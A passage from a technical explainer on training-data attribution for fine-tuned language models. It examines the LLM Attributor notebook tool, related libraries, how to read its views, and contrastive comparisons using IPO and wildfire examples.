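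Lee and colleagues offer little evidence that the changes help. They cite earlier research on training order and say they observed the problem with free-form prompts, but they give no measurements of it. They also don't compare the median with the final checkpoint alone, or reshuffled training with a fixed order. The two usage scenarios show what the tool can do, but neither tests the median. In the shorter 2025 version of the paper, they repeat the explanation about training order without mentioning the median or adding an evaluation.

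DataInf might struggle with free-form prompts for other reasons. Its approximation could be less accurate there, or the task could be harder than matching templates. The checkpoints come from a single training run, so they differ in the amount of training as well as the order of the data. Early checkpoints are further from the minimum that the influence formula assumes. To separate the effect of order, someone would need to train several models on the same documents in different orders and compare the scores.

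A developer can look at the score for each checkpoint before relying on the median. If a document ranks near the top at every checkpoint, its high rank probably doesn't depend on one moment in training. This checks only stability, since a method can give the same wrong result at every checkpoint.

### Storing the gradients

LLM Attributor computes the gradient of each training document at each checkpoint in a single preprocessing step, then reuses the saved gradients for later queries.

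The files can be very large. With Kwon and colleagues' LoRA settings, each gradient contains 6.55 million numbers and takes up about 26 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. A dataset of 2,000 documents with 3 checkpoints needs 6,000 gradients:

6.55 million × 4 bytes × 2,000 documents × 3 checkpoints ≈ 157 gigabytes

Storing the LoRA gradients for 10,000 documents at 5 checkpoints takes about 1.3 terabytes at 4 bytes per number, or half that at 2 bytes. LoRA makes this storage feasible, because a single gradient for all 13 billion parameters of the original model would take up 52 gigabytes.

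A query can still be slow when the training gradients are already saved, because the DataInf algorithm goes through them twice for each query, first to compute the correction and then to score the documents. If the gradients don't fit in memory, the computer has to read them from disk on each pass. At 3 gigabytes per second, reading 157 gigabytes takes about 52 seconds, so two passes take nearly two minutes.

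The gradients remain valid as long as the model's weights and the training data stay the same. A developer who corrects the data and fine-tunes again gets new checkpoints and has to repeat the preprocessing, so it makes sense to ask all questions about one version of a model before training the next.

### Larger models and newer libraries

As of 2026, several open-source libraries can compute scores for larger models. Bergson, Kronfluence, LogIX and dattri-LLM are built for large language models, and all four can compute plain gradient products and scores based on EK-FAC, the approximation to the curvature matrix that Grosse and colleagues used.

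In a typical layer of a model, the gradient for one token is the product of two much shorter lists, the numbers entering the layer and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC therefore computes statistics for each list separately and combines them. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, it works mainly with two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices instead of one with more than 26 million rows and columns.

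Projection uses the same structure to shrink the gradients. It multiplies each gradient, a long list of numbers, by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. Most attribution methods need only the dot products between gradients, and these stay roughly the same after projection. *TRAK*, an attribution method from 2023, builds on classical results about such projections.

In most of their speed tests, Liu and colleagues shorten both lists to 64 numbers each, leaving 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per layer. Their largest model has 111 billion parameters, so its full gradient would take up about 444 gigabytes. The projected gradient covers 560 layers and takes up about 9 megabytes at the same precision, around a third the size of the unprojected LoRA gradient in the storage example above.

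Projection discards information, and the effect on accuracy varies. On a model with 7 billion parameters, projection cut the time for EK-FAC from 3,444 seconds to 126, but the scores matched the results of retraining less closely.

Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. They tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters on four H200 graphics processors, using training passages of 512 tokens. The table shows their results for EK-FAC.

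| Library | Projects gradients | Reuses saved training gradients | Passages per second, 3-billion-parameter model | Largest model completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Yes | Yes | 116 | 110 billion |
| LogIX | Yes | Yes | 25.6 | 32 billion |
| Bergson | Yes | Yes | 1 | 7 billion |
| Kronfluence | No | No | 1 | 3 billion |

In this test, dattri-LLM used projected curvature matrices while Bergson and Kronfluence used full-size ones, so the results are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on one graphics processor with the same batch size for every library. With EK-FAC, no projection and a single query, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds, Bergson 278 and Kronfluence 347. For plain gradient products, one of the competitors was a second or two faster than dattri-LLM in three of the four setups. The advantage of dattri-LLM therefore seems to depend heavily on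 projection and on how many documents fit in memory at once.

On a model with 110 billion parameters, dattri-LLM processed 5.6 passages per second with EK-FAC. At that speed, a fine-tuning set of 2,000 passages would take about six minutes, and a million passages about two days.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) describes two ways of dealing with storage. Bergson can save the training gradients to disk and search them for each new query. Alternatively, it can stream the training data and keep only the scores for a fixed set of queries. Streaming needs very little space and no projection, but a new query requires another pass through all the training data. It works well for investigating one known mistake, while saved gradients are better for exploring a model in a notebook.

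Bergson also includes methods that address TracIn's main weakness. MAGIC works backward through the entire training run, so it includes each document's effect on all later steps. SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments. Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to MAGIC that a developer has the time and hardware to run. In Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, MAGIC took 1,265 seconds to handle 64 queries, whereas projected EK-FAC took 15 seconds.

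Training only a LoRA adapter reduces the computing resources that any of these methods needs, and Quirke and colleagues used one to run MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues considered EK-FAC difficult to apply to LoRA, but Bergson now supports both. DataInf is also available outside LLM Attributor in dattri, an older library that Liu and colleagues built on to create dattri-LLM.

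None of the four libraries appears to come with an interactive viewer. Quirke et al. and Liu et al. print examples of training text as fixed images, with the high-scoring tokens shaded. They don't mention a viewer when describing Kronfluence and LogIX.

LLM Attributor could fill this gap. It accepts any method that gives each training document a score for a selected piece of text, and adding a method requires only a new function. Lee and colleagues included TracIn as an example. A developer could write a similar function to load scores from Bergson or dattri-LLM, after checking that positive scores mean the same thing in that tool as in LLM Attributor.

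## Running a tool in a notebook and reading the result for one output

A notebook suits attribution work because the model, the training data and the display can share one session. A developer who has fine-tuned a model there already has the data in a variable and the checkpoints in a folder, and can pass both to a visual tool in a few lines of code. With a separate application, they would have to export the scores and documents and load them again after every change to the data.

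*SuperNOVA* (Wang, Munechika and colleagues, 2024) surveys 163 tools that show interactive visualizations in Python notebooks. The tools came from research papers and a search of 8.6 million GitHub notebooks. The survey helps explain how such displays work and what can go wrong with them. Three of its four authors also worked on LLM Attributor.

### How a display gets into a cell

The code in a notebook runs in a Python process, the kernel, which keeps its variables in memory until the user restarts it. The notebook is a web page, and a display like LLM Attributor's is a smaller web page that appears beneath a cell, usually inside a frame. Wang and colleagues group tools by how data moves between the kernel and this smaller page.

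A few tools have no direct connection. TensorBoard, which charts a model's progress during training, reads log files instead. Most tools have a one-way connection, in which the kernel converts the data to text and sends it to the page. The user can then click and scroll, but their selections don't reach the kernel. Tools with a two-way connection send the selections back to the kernel. For example, when the user selects part of a map in the mapping tool pydeck, the selection becomes a variable that later cells can use.

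A two-way connection seems ideal for picking out phrases, but notebook platforms have different security rules, so developers have to write separate code for them and such tools tend to work on fewer platforms. These tools can also change a variable without the user noticing. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that notebook users often struggle to keep track of the state of different cells, and recommend clear feedback when a display changes something.

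LLM Attributor works in Jupyter, Google Colab and VS Code. Lee and colleagues describe a manual way to pass selections, in which the user highlights words in one cell, gets the position numbers of their tokens, and gives these numbers to a function in another cell. This takes an extra step, but it can leave a record in the code of exactly which tokens the scores refer to.

Each display stays beneath the cell that created it, so a developer can attribute two phrases in separate cells and scroll between the results. But an old display also stays after the developer retrains the model, and is easy to mistake for a result from the new version.

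### Installing the library and pointing it to a model

The installation command, `pip install llm-attributor`, may not install all of the library's code. PyPI lists version 0.1.1 as a source archive of 35.5 kilobytes and a ready-built package of only 1.4 kilobytes. Pip normally chooses the ready-built package, which looks too small to contain the code. If the import fails after a successful installation, the developer can try downloading the code from GitHub and importing that copy.

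Anyone planning a project around the library may want to check its repository for recent changes first. As of April 2025, the repository of Lee and colleagues had last changed in June 2024. According to a catalogue's June 2026 check of the code, the last change was on September 17, 2025, and the repository had no tagged releases and no file listing the other libraries the code needs. A new user may have to work out compatible versions of those libraries from the import statements.

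The project is still public, and in July 2026 it was the first one pinned on the GitHub page of the Polo Club of Data Science, the Georgia Tech group that develops it. But few people seem to use it. The package from Lee and colleagues had 86 downloads in one month in early 2025, so a new user may well run into bugs that nobody has reported.

The developer then tells the library where to find the model and data. With example folder names, the code looks like this:

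```python
from LLMAttributor import LLMAttributor

attributor = LLMAttributor(
    llama2_dir="models/llama2-13b-chat",
    tokenizer_dir="models/llama2-13b-chat",
    model_save_dir="runs/finance-01",
    train_dataset=finance_data
)
```

The first two arguments point to the original LLaMA2 model and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Lee and colleagues say both are needed if the developer has not yet fine-tuned the model. The third is the folder that holds, or will hold, the fine-tuned model. The last is the training set whose documents the tool will score and display.

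As the argument names suggest, this setup is for LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Lee and colleagues don't describe support for other models. Using a newer model would probably require changing at least the code that loads it.

It is safest to use a new folder for each training run, so that the gradients saved for different versions don't get mixed up.

The repository also contains two demonstration notebooks, one for the disaster articles and one for the finance questions. Running one of these first makes it easier to tell an installation problem from a problem with the user's own model.

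### Preprocessing, generating and selecting

LLM Attributor saves the training gradients the first time a developer requests an attribution. The developer can also start this step with the `preprocess` function, and running it in a separate cell is usually better because saving the gradients can take a long time and fill a disk. The earlier estimate was 157 gigabytes for 2,000 documents and three checkpoints. On a hosted service such as Colab, the local disk is temporary, so the developer needs to save the gradients elsewhere to use them in a later session.

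The `generate` function produces the model's answer to a prompt, and repeated calls can give different answers. In the wildfire example, the model named different causes at different times. It helps to generate several answers to see how common the puzzling one is, then copy that answer into the notebook as fixed text.

The `attribute` function takes a prompt and a text as arguments, so a developer can use it on an answer from an earlier session, such as one a user reported a week earlier. The developer also needs the original prompt, including any system instructions the user didn't see. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so a different prompt would change the scores.

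By default, the scores cover the whole answer. If the answer has 200 tokens and the user is interested in a 25-token definition, the other 175 tokens also affect the ranking. The `select_tokens` function displays the text, lets the user highlight a phrase with the mouse, and provides the position numbers of the highlighted tokens.

A selection works better when it includes a token where the model could easily have written something else. When a model is almost certain of the next token, the loss on that token is close to zero, and so is its gradient. For example, a finance model is probably almost certain to write "Offering" after "Initial Public", so selecting only "Offering" would give every document a tiny score.

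Wang and colleagues note that notebook users often run cells out of order. In attribution work, the resulting mistakes are hard to spot. Suppose tokens 12 to 36 contain the definition in the first answer. If the developer reruns `generate` and the new answer begins differently, tokens 12 to 36 now contain other words. The `attribute` function can still return a normal-looking list of documents, but for the wrong phrase.

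The document numbers can become mismatched in a similar way. If the developer filters the training set after preprocessing, document 273 in the new set may not be the document whose gradient the tool saved as number 273. The display could then show one document's score next to another document's text.

The developer can catch some of these mistakes by printing the selected words and the model's folder name just above the display. Before relying on a result, the developer should also restart the kernel and run the notebook from the top, using the fixed copy of the answer. If the notebook calls `generate` again, the result may be for a different answer.

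### Reading the Main View

Running `attribute` opens the Main View. It lists the two documents with the highest scores and the two with the lowest, and the user can raise this to ten of each from a menu. Each entry shows the document's number, its score and its first few words. Clicking an entry opens the full text and any metadata in the dataset, such as the address of the original web page.

A ranked list has a first document even when no document had much effect, so the gap between scores is more informative than rank. If the top two scores are 0.31 and 0.05, the first document is worth reading closely.

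If every score is positive, the documents with the lowest scores are just the least helpful ones. The developer should check that a document's score is negative before concluding that it made the phrase less likely.

The menu lets the view list at most twenty documents, or 0.2 percent of a training set of 10,000. Raising the number to ten is a sensible first step, since ten was the number of examples requested in most answers to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues.

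#### One score for a whole document

LLM Attributor scores each training document as a whole. It doesn't show which part accounts for the score, though a document may be several pages long and contain only one sentence about the subject. Lee and colleagues leave scores for individual tokens to future work.

This makes it easy to misread the full text. A reader who opens a high-scoring document will naturally look for a sentence that resembles the model's answer and assume it explains the score, but the score could be due to a phrase elsewhere or the document's general style.

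To investigate further, a developer could compute a separate gradient for each sentence in the document, keeping the earlier sentences as context. If one sentence has a much larger gradient product with the query text than the others, that sentence is a better candidate than the one that only looks similar. The token shading in Bergson and dattri-LLM serves the same purpose.

#### Keywords

Next to the list are ten keywords from the displayed documents with the highest scores and ten from those with the lowest. LLM Attributor chooses them with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This method favors words that appear often in a particular document but in few documents overall. In its basic form, the weight of a word is

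weight = (times the word appears in the document) × log(number of documents / number of documents that contain the word)

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, of which 800 contain "stock" and 10 contain "ipo". In a document that uses "stock" ten times and "ipo" twice, "stock" has a weight of 10 × log(1.25) = 2.2 and "ipo" has a weight of 2 × log(100) = 9.2 (with natural logarithms). The weight of "ipo" is higher, even though the document uses it less, because fewer documents in the collection contain it.

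Lee and colleagues don't specify which documents they count for the second part of the formula. If they count only two displayed documents, a word that appears in both gets a weight of zero (log(2/2) = 0), so the keywords can miss the subject that the documents share. (Some versions of TF-IDF adjust the formula to avoid this.) A shared subject can stand out if they count the whole training set instead.

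In either case, the keywords describe only the displayed documents, so they may change when the developer displays ten documents instead of two. They also don't directly reflect the attribution score, because TF-IDF finds unusual words whether or not they relate to the model's answer. In the disaster example, the keywords for the low-scoring documents include "constitutes" and "lawful", which have little to do with the cause of a fire.

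Hovering over a keyword highlights the documents that contain it. This helps the reader find a passage in a long list, but it works like an ordinary word search, and a document that supports a claim may well have the same keywords as one that rejects it.

#### The histogram

The histogram is the only part of the view that covers the whole training set. It shows how many documents have scores in each range, and hovering over a bar highlights the documents in it.

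A single influential document can be almost invisible in a histogram. If a bar for 1,000 documents is 200 pixels high, a bar for one document at the same scale is a fifth of a pixel high. The developer should therefore use the list to find outliers and the histogram to see how the rest of the scores are distributed.

Many small scores can also add up to more than one large one. Suppose that at a single checkpoint the top document has a score of 0.3, and 2,000 others have an average score of 0.001. The others have a combined score of 2, more than six times that of the top document. Reading the first few documents would give a poor picture of where the answer came from. (The histogram shows medians over several checkpoints, which don't add up in this way, so it can only suggest that many documents contributed.)

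Scores may be close to zero because the training set contains nothing relevant or because the model learned the phrase before fine-tuning. The model may also be so certain of the selected tokens that their gradient is tiny, in which case even the document that taught it the phrase could have a low score.

### Checking the definition of an IPO

In Lee and colleagues' finance scenario, Louis, the college technologist, fine-tunes LLaMA2-13B-Chat on wealth-alpaca-lora, an open dataset of questions and answers about finance. He asks the model what "IPO" means in the stock market, and it writes a paragraph. Louis is mainly concerned about the definition, so he uses `select_tokens` to highlight the words that spell out the abbreviation and explain it.

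The Main View lists documents 273 and 545 at the top. Louis notices "ipo" among the keywords and hovers over it, which shows that document 273 contains the word. He opens the document and finds a question about why a stock's opening price might differ from its offering price. The answer includes the definition from Wikipedia that persuades him to trust the model's text.

The definition of an IPO as a company's first sale of shares to the public is well established, so Louis probably does no harm. But his method would have given the same result if the definition had been wrong. If a model trained on document 273 repeats its definition 90 percent of the time, whether or not the definition is correct, then agreement between the model's output and the document is no evidence that either is right.

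A source is useful for checking a claim when it is independent of the text making the claim. The better the attribution, the less independent the training document is. If the model learned its definition from document 273, comparing the two is like comparing a copy with its original. The reference to Wikipedia helps only if Louis opens the article, because the person who wrote the training answer could have misquoted it.

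The model also may not have learned the definition from document 273. LLaMA2's pretraining data almost certainly included many explanations of IPOs, and the Main View ranks only the fine-tuning documents. Louis could ask the original model the same question. If it gives much the same definition, fine-tuning probably wasn't the main source, regardless of the ranking.

Louis also chose his evidence selectively. Document 545 had one of the two highest scores, but there is no mention of him opening it. He picked document 273 because it contained the word he was looking for, and he could have found it by searching the training set for "ipo" without computing any scores. A search would also have found any other definitions in the data, including ones that contradict the model. If document 545 has nothing to do with IPOs, that is a reason to doubt that the scores found the source of the definition.

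Finally, Louis checked one definition but accepted the whole paragraph. The rest might be wrong about who can buy the shares or how a company sets the price, and the scores for the selected tokens don't apply to those claims.

Lee and colleagues report no user study in either the 2024 paper or the 2025 version. This is common for such tools, as Wang and colleagues found few user studies of whether notebook visualizations are effective.

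A useful study could give developers several fine-tuned models, some trained on a document with a planted error. One group would use the Main View and the other an ordinary text search. Researchers could compare how often each group found the document with the error, how long it took, and how often they wrongly blamed another document. The comparison with text search matters because a text search might have worked just as well for Louis.

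### Saving and sharing the notebook

A notebook file stores the output of each cell along with the code. If a cell displays training documents, the file may contain their text, which anyone who receives the notebook can read.

The file may also contain more text than the screen shows. LLM Attributor appears to use a one-way connection, since users have to pass their selections to the next function themselves. Such a page can't request more text from the kernel when someone clicks on a document or changes the menu, so everything those actions can reveal must be in the page from the start. The Main View would then contain up to twenty full documents, even when only the first few words of four of them are visible.

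These outputs are easy to read. For their survey, Wang and colleagues scanned the saved outputs of public notebooks for embedded scripts and found about 55,000 notebooks with interactive visualizations. Someone could search public notebooks for medical records or customer messages in much the same way.

Lee and colleagues advise extra care before displaying or sharing results that involve sensitive training data. At a minimum, the developer should clear the outputs before sending the notebook to anyone who isn't allowed to see the training set. The developer should also clear them before first uploading the notebook to a service such as GitHub, because deleting them later doesn't remove them from earlier versions of the file. Clearing the outputs doesn't change the code cells, so any private text pasted there as a prompt or an answer remains.

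Displays can also disappear when someone reopens a notebook. A display that depends on the kernel stops working when the session ends. Jupyter may also block scripts in a notebook that isn't marked as trusted, as is often the case with files from another person. The space below the cell may then look empty even though the training text is still in the file.

For both reasons, it is better to keep the findings in a separate table, with the number and score of each important document. The table should also identify the model version, dataset version and prompt. It should include the full answer and the selected words, because token numbers are of little use without the exact text they refer to.

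## Comparing the model's text with text of your own

To find out why the model blamed "directed-energy weapons" and not "dry weather", the developer has to compare the scores for both phrases. An article about the search for the cause of the Hawaii fires, for example, could score high for both.

### Why this text and not that one

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes a contrastive explanation as an answer to the question "why P, rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is an alternative (the foil). The idea comes from philosophy and social science. In the paper's example, a company hires a candidate. The candidate's application is one cause of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the company hired this person instead of turning them down, because it could only turn down someone who had applied. Similarly,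 the candidate's degree doesn't explain why the company chose them over another candidate with the same degree.

People often have a foil, or alternative answer, in mind without stating it, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that an explanation may answer a different question from the one the reader had. A developer who asks why a model blamed directed-energy weapons may be asking why it didn't blame dry weather, why it didn't blame a power line, or why it didn't answer "I don't know". Each question needs a different comparison text.

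*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to a language model's choice of the next word. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary prompt highlighting usually gives the most weight to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig scored the difference between the outputs for two words, "dog" stood out as the reason for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" as the reason for "barking" over "walking".

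They also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 had favored. With no explanation, the students were right 61.4 percent of the time. Contrastive highlighting raised this to between 64.6 and 65.6 percent, depending on the method. This was about one and a half percentage points higher than with ordinary highlighting, a small but statistically significant gain.

People may explain things contrastively less often than the theory assumes. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed a person's medical occupation. One group explained why the person was, say, a nurse, and the other explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. The second group marked about four words on average and the first about eight, but the two groups agreed with each other about as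 well as the people within each group did. This objection is weaker for a developer who already has a particular alternative in mind.

All three studies looked at the input. The best evidence that contrasts help with training data comes from *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* by Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022). They argue that finding the documents that made a wrong output likely isn't enough, because removing them might just replace one wrong answer with another. When there are only two labels, making one less likely makes the other more likely, but a text generator has countless alternatives.

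Ladhak and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a set of news summaries, for example by changing "London" to "Belfast" in 1,234 of them, and training a model on the result. They took five of the model's wrong summaries, corrected the name in each, and searched for training summaries that pushed the model toward the wrong version rather than the corrected one. On a measure where 100 means every planted error ranks above every clean summary, the full method scored 96.4, and 17.7 without the contrast. TracIn scored 2.1 on its own and 86.8 after they added the contrast and a classifier trained on the scores.

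The contrast probably helped so much because only one name in each summary was wrong. Without the contrast, most of the score comes from words that both versions share. A developer can get some of this benefit by selecting only the disputed phrase.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that how much a contrast helps depends on the question. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether attribution found those sentences. For grammar, scores for a correct sentence such as "The boy hurt himself" were not enough alone, and the contrast with "The boy hurt herself" was essential. For facts, the rankings with and without the contrast were fairly similar, and neither was very good. Even with the contrast, at most 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts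 of the fact, such as Paris and France.

### The Comparison View

LLM Attributor's Comparison View shows the training documents for two texts side by side. The developer can type the second text from scratch or start from the model's answer and add, delete or change words in it. Editing is safer for a long answer because the rest of the text stays the same. Lee and colleagues call the editing function `text_edit` in most places but `edit_text` in one caption, so if one name causes an error, the other may work. The function returns the edited text, which the developer then passes to `compare`.

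The model's text always appears on the left in blue, and the developer's text on the right in orange, with the tokens under examination underlined. Each column has its own document list and keywords, which work as they do in the Main View. Below them, a two-sided histogram shows the scores for the model's text on one side and those for the developer's text on the other.

Each column ranks the documents separately. A document can therefore be fifth on the left and four-hundredth on the right, and the developer will see only one of its scores. The histogram doesn't solve this problem. If document A scores 0.3 for the left text and 0 for the right, and document B has the reverse scores, the two sides of the histogram look identical even though each document scores much higher for one text than for the other.

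A scatter plot could add what the two lists leave out, showing each document as a point with its score for the model's text on one axis and its score for the developer's text on the other. Documents with equal scores would lie on the diagonal, and those with a higher score for one text would lie off it. The Comparison View doesn't include this plot, but a developer who can get the underlying scores could make one in the next cell.

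### The wildfire scenario

Lee and colleagues demonstrate the Comparison View using the example of a developer named Megan, who is building a question-answering system for disaster researchers. She fine-tunes LLaMA2-13B-Chat on online articles about recent disasters and shares the model. Several researchers then report that it blames the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on directed-energy weapons.

Megan first generates more answers to the same question and finds that the model occasionally gives "dry weather" as the cause. She takes one of these answers, changes "dry weather" to "directed-energy weapons", and runs `compare`. This puts the conspiracy theory in the right-hand column, which normally holds the developer's own text, although the model often writes the theory too.

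Most of the top documents for "dry weather" have little to do with the Hawaii fires. One in the published screenshot is about evacuations ahead of a storm called Hilary. In the column for "directed-energy weapons", the top document is number 1388, the post on X, which begins by claiming that Joe Biden had confirmed their use. The histogram shows that most scores for "dry weather" are close to zero, while those for "directed-energy weapons" tend to be positive.

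Megan concludes that document 1388 is the main reason for the false answer and that the training set contains too little accurate information about the fires. She deletes that post, adds reliable articles about the cause, and fine-tunes the model again. The new model consistently gives answers such as "dry and gusty weather conditions".

#### What else could explain the scores

Document 1388 is a plausible source. Meta released LLaMA2 in July 2023, a few weeks before the wildfires, so the original model could not have learned about them in pretraining. The source of the model's text is therefore much clearer here than for the definition of an IPO.

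The explanation for "dry weather" is less certain. Megan would see scores close to zero if her data contained too little about the fires. But the original model almost certainly learned in pretraining that dry weather makes wildfires more likely, so the answer could be a sensible guess based on that. Megan could check by asking the original model what usually causes fires in dry grassland.

The histogram also makes it harder to attribute "directed-energy weapons" to document 1388. If the scores for that phrase lean positive across the training set, many documents each made it slightly more likely, and their combined effect could be larger than that of one post. Other posts could also have spread the same theory. PolitiFact quotes one that blamed "Direct Energy Weapons" and another that used the abbreviation "D.E.W.", and a search for the exact phrase in the model's answer would miss both.

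Megan's preferred answer isn't quite right either. According to ABC News' *Things to know about the investigations into the deadly wildfire* (2024), official investigators found that the fire that destroyed much of Lahaina rekindled from one that started that morning, when a broken power line hit the ground. In Maui Now's *Lahaina wildfire ruled ‘accidental,’ caused by downed power line*, the fire chief explains that the utility had re-energized broken lines. The dry weather did not start the fire, although dry vegetation caught fire. To find out why the model never mentions a power line, Megan would need to compare its answer with a third text.

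#### Which change fixed the model

Megan removed the post and added the articles before the same training run, so she can't tell from the result which change worked. Removing the post may have been enough by itself, adding the articles may have been enough, or both may have been necessary. Finding out would take two more training runs, one with only the post removed and one with only the articles added.

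The answer would affect how she maintains the model. If removing the conspiracy posts caused the improvement, she should look for more posts like document 1388. If adding the articles caused it, she could look for reliable sources on other disasters instead, and a few remaining conspiracy posts might do little harm. Attribution would be much more useful in the first case, because she doesn't need scores to find reliable articles about the fires.

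The repair may also have fixed only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues don't report how many answers Megan checked after the repair. Viral posts also claimed that rich residents had started the fires to take land, according to the BBC's *Hawaii wildfires*. A model that no longer mentions directed-energy weapons could still repeat that theory if posts about it remain in the data.

Ladhak and colleagues provide a cleaner example of a repair because they only removed data. They corrected 20 summaries in which a model had named people who weren't in the source article, then used the differences between the original and corrected versions to find similar errors in the training set. After they removed 50,000 training examples, the share of summaries with invented people fell from 18.1 to 5.2 percent. Removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn lowered it only to 17.9 percent. Their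 method differed from TracIn in other ways too, so using the corrected summaries may not account for all of the improvement over TracIn.

### Subtracting one score from another

Suppose two documents have these scores:

| Document | Score for the model's text | Score for the developer's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

Document 1 is at the top of both columns. The model may have learned about the subject from it, but it made both texts more likely by almost the same amount. Document 2 made the model's text more likely and the other text less likely, so it better explains the preference. In a training set of several thousand documents, a score of 0.10 might not be in the top ten.

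A document can also explain why the model preferred its own text without having made that text more likely. If a document scores −0.02 for the model's text and −0.40 for the developer's, it made both less likely, but the developer's much more so. The difference of 0.38 is larger than for either document in the table. The developer would find this document at the bottom of the right-hand column, so it is worth reading the lowest-ranked documents too. In the wildfire scenario, Megan opens only the post at the top, so she would miss a document like this.

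The subtraction follows from the influence formula. If v₁ and v₂ are the gradients of the two texts and g is the document's gradient, then

score for text 1 − score for text 2 = v₁′H⁻¹g − v₂′H⁻¹g = (v₁ − v₂)′H⁻¹g

The last expression is the document's score for the gap between the two losses. The loss on a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the difference estimates how much the document shifts the model's odds of producing one text rather than the other. This works when the tool sums the loss over tokens. If it averages the loss instead, the developer should multiply each score by the number of selected tokens before subtracting.

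*Concept Influence* (2026) defines attribution for any differentiable measure of a model's behavior, so a tool could rank documents by their influence on the gap between the model's text and the developer's. The developer would then read one list instead of two. Subtracting one text's score from the other's is less straightforward with cosine scores such as GradCos, because the method first divides each text's gradient by its magnitude.

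When the tool doesn't provide every score, the lists can still give a minimum for the difference. Suppose document 1388 scores 0.31 for "directed-energy weapons" in the right column and isn't among the ten highest for "dry weather" in the left, where the tenth score is 0.05. Its score for "dry weather" can't be higher than 0.05, so its score for "directed-energy weapons" is at least 0.26 higher. Showing ten documents in each column instead of two raises this minimum.

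#### The median can reverse the answer

LLM Attributor's scores are medians over several checkpoints, and subtracting two medians is not the same as taking the median of the differences. In this example, one document has scores at three checkpoints:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Developer's text | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
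| Difference | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

The document favored the model's text at two of the three checkpoints, and the median difference is +1. But the Comparison View would show 2 on the left and 5 on the right, a difference of −3, which suggests that the document favored the developer's text.

Subtracting at each checkpoint and then taking the median is better, because each difference compares the two texts under the same version of the model. With averages, the order doesn't matter. The average scores here are 4 and 3.67, and their difference, 0.33, is also the average of the three differences. When the sign of the difference changes between checkpoints, as it does here, the developer should treat it as uncertain which text the document is more strongly linked to, whichever method they use.

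### Choosing the text to compare

A comparison is easiest to interpret when the two texts differ in only one phrase. If Megan had changed "dry weather" to "directed-energy weapons, according to officials", the words "according to officials" might have brought press releases and government statements into the right-hand column.

Selecting only the changed phrase avoids two problems that can arise if she attributes the whole answer. First, the shared words before the change have the same gradient in both texts, so the two columns may show nearly the same documents at the top. Second, the shared words after the change may be more surprising in one text than in the other. "And strong winds" is a natural continuation of "dry weather" but a surprising one after "directed-energy weapons", so documents about wind may rise in the right-hand column.

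#### Length and format

If the tool adds up the loss over tokens, a longer phrase tends to have larger scores, so its side of the histogram looks wider even if its documents are no more relevant. Megan's comparison has this weakness because "directed-energy weapons" almost certainly has more tokens than "dry weather". She could lengthen the second phrase to something like "unusually dry and windy weather" and see whether the two sides become more alike.

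Format can have an even larger effect. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks so that the same question could have a true-or-false, multiple-choice or JSON (a data format) answer, and then compared the gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same type of answer had a similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark with different types of answer had a similarity of about zero.

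A developer who compares the model's paragraph with a bulleted list may therefore see lists in one column and ordinary prose in the other, regardless of the texts' content. Kim and colleagues tested short benchmark answers, so the effect may be weaker for longer text, but it is easy to give both texts the same layout.

The length of the training documents can also distort the ranking. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top ten sentences for facts, 22 percent were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same magnitude, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A developer who adds such a method to LLM Attributor should be suspicious if most of the top documents are only a few words long.

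#### Paraphrases

Testing several wordings of the same claim can show whether a document's score depends on meaning or on a particular phrase. Megan could try "direct energy weapons", "an energy beam" and "a laser attack". If document 1388 stays near the top each time, it probably supports the claim. If it drops out when the phrase changes, its score may mostly reflect the wording.

She could also keep the phrase and change the place. If the post scores just as high when the question is about a fire in Canada, the model may have learned to connect the weapons with wildfires in general. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the models they trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact, 66 percent mentioned only one of its two parts and 19 percent mentioned both. In Megan's case, an article about military lasers could appear in the right-hand column without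 mentioning Hawaii.

#### Probability

The developer should check the probability the model assigns to each phrase. For a single token with probability p, the gradient at the model's output score for that token has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90 percent and 0.9 when p is 10 percent. An unlikely phrase can therefore have larger positive and negative scores for every document, which widens its side of the histogram.

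Probability doesn't seem to explain the histogram in the wildfire case. The model wrote "directed-energy weapons" often and "dry weather" only occasionally, so "dry weather" should have had the larger gradient, but its scores were close to zero. A lack of relevant documents, or an answer learned in pretraining, is a more plausible explanation.

A developer may have a good reason to use a very unlikely comparison text. For example, they may want to understand why the model never mentions a broken power line. But the right-hand column will list documents even if nothing in the training set mentions a power line.

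#### Several answers

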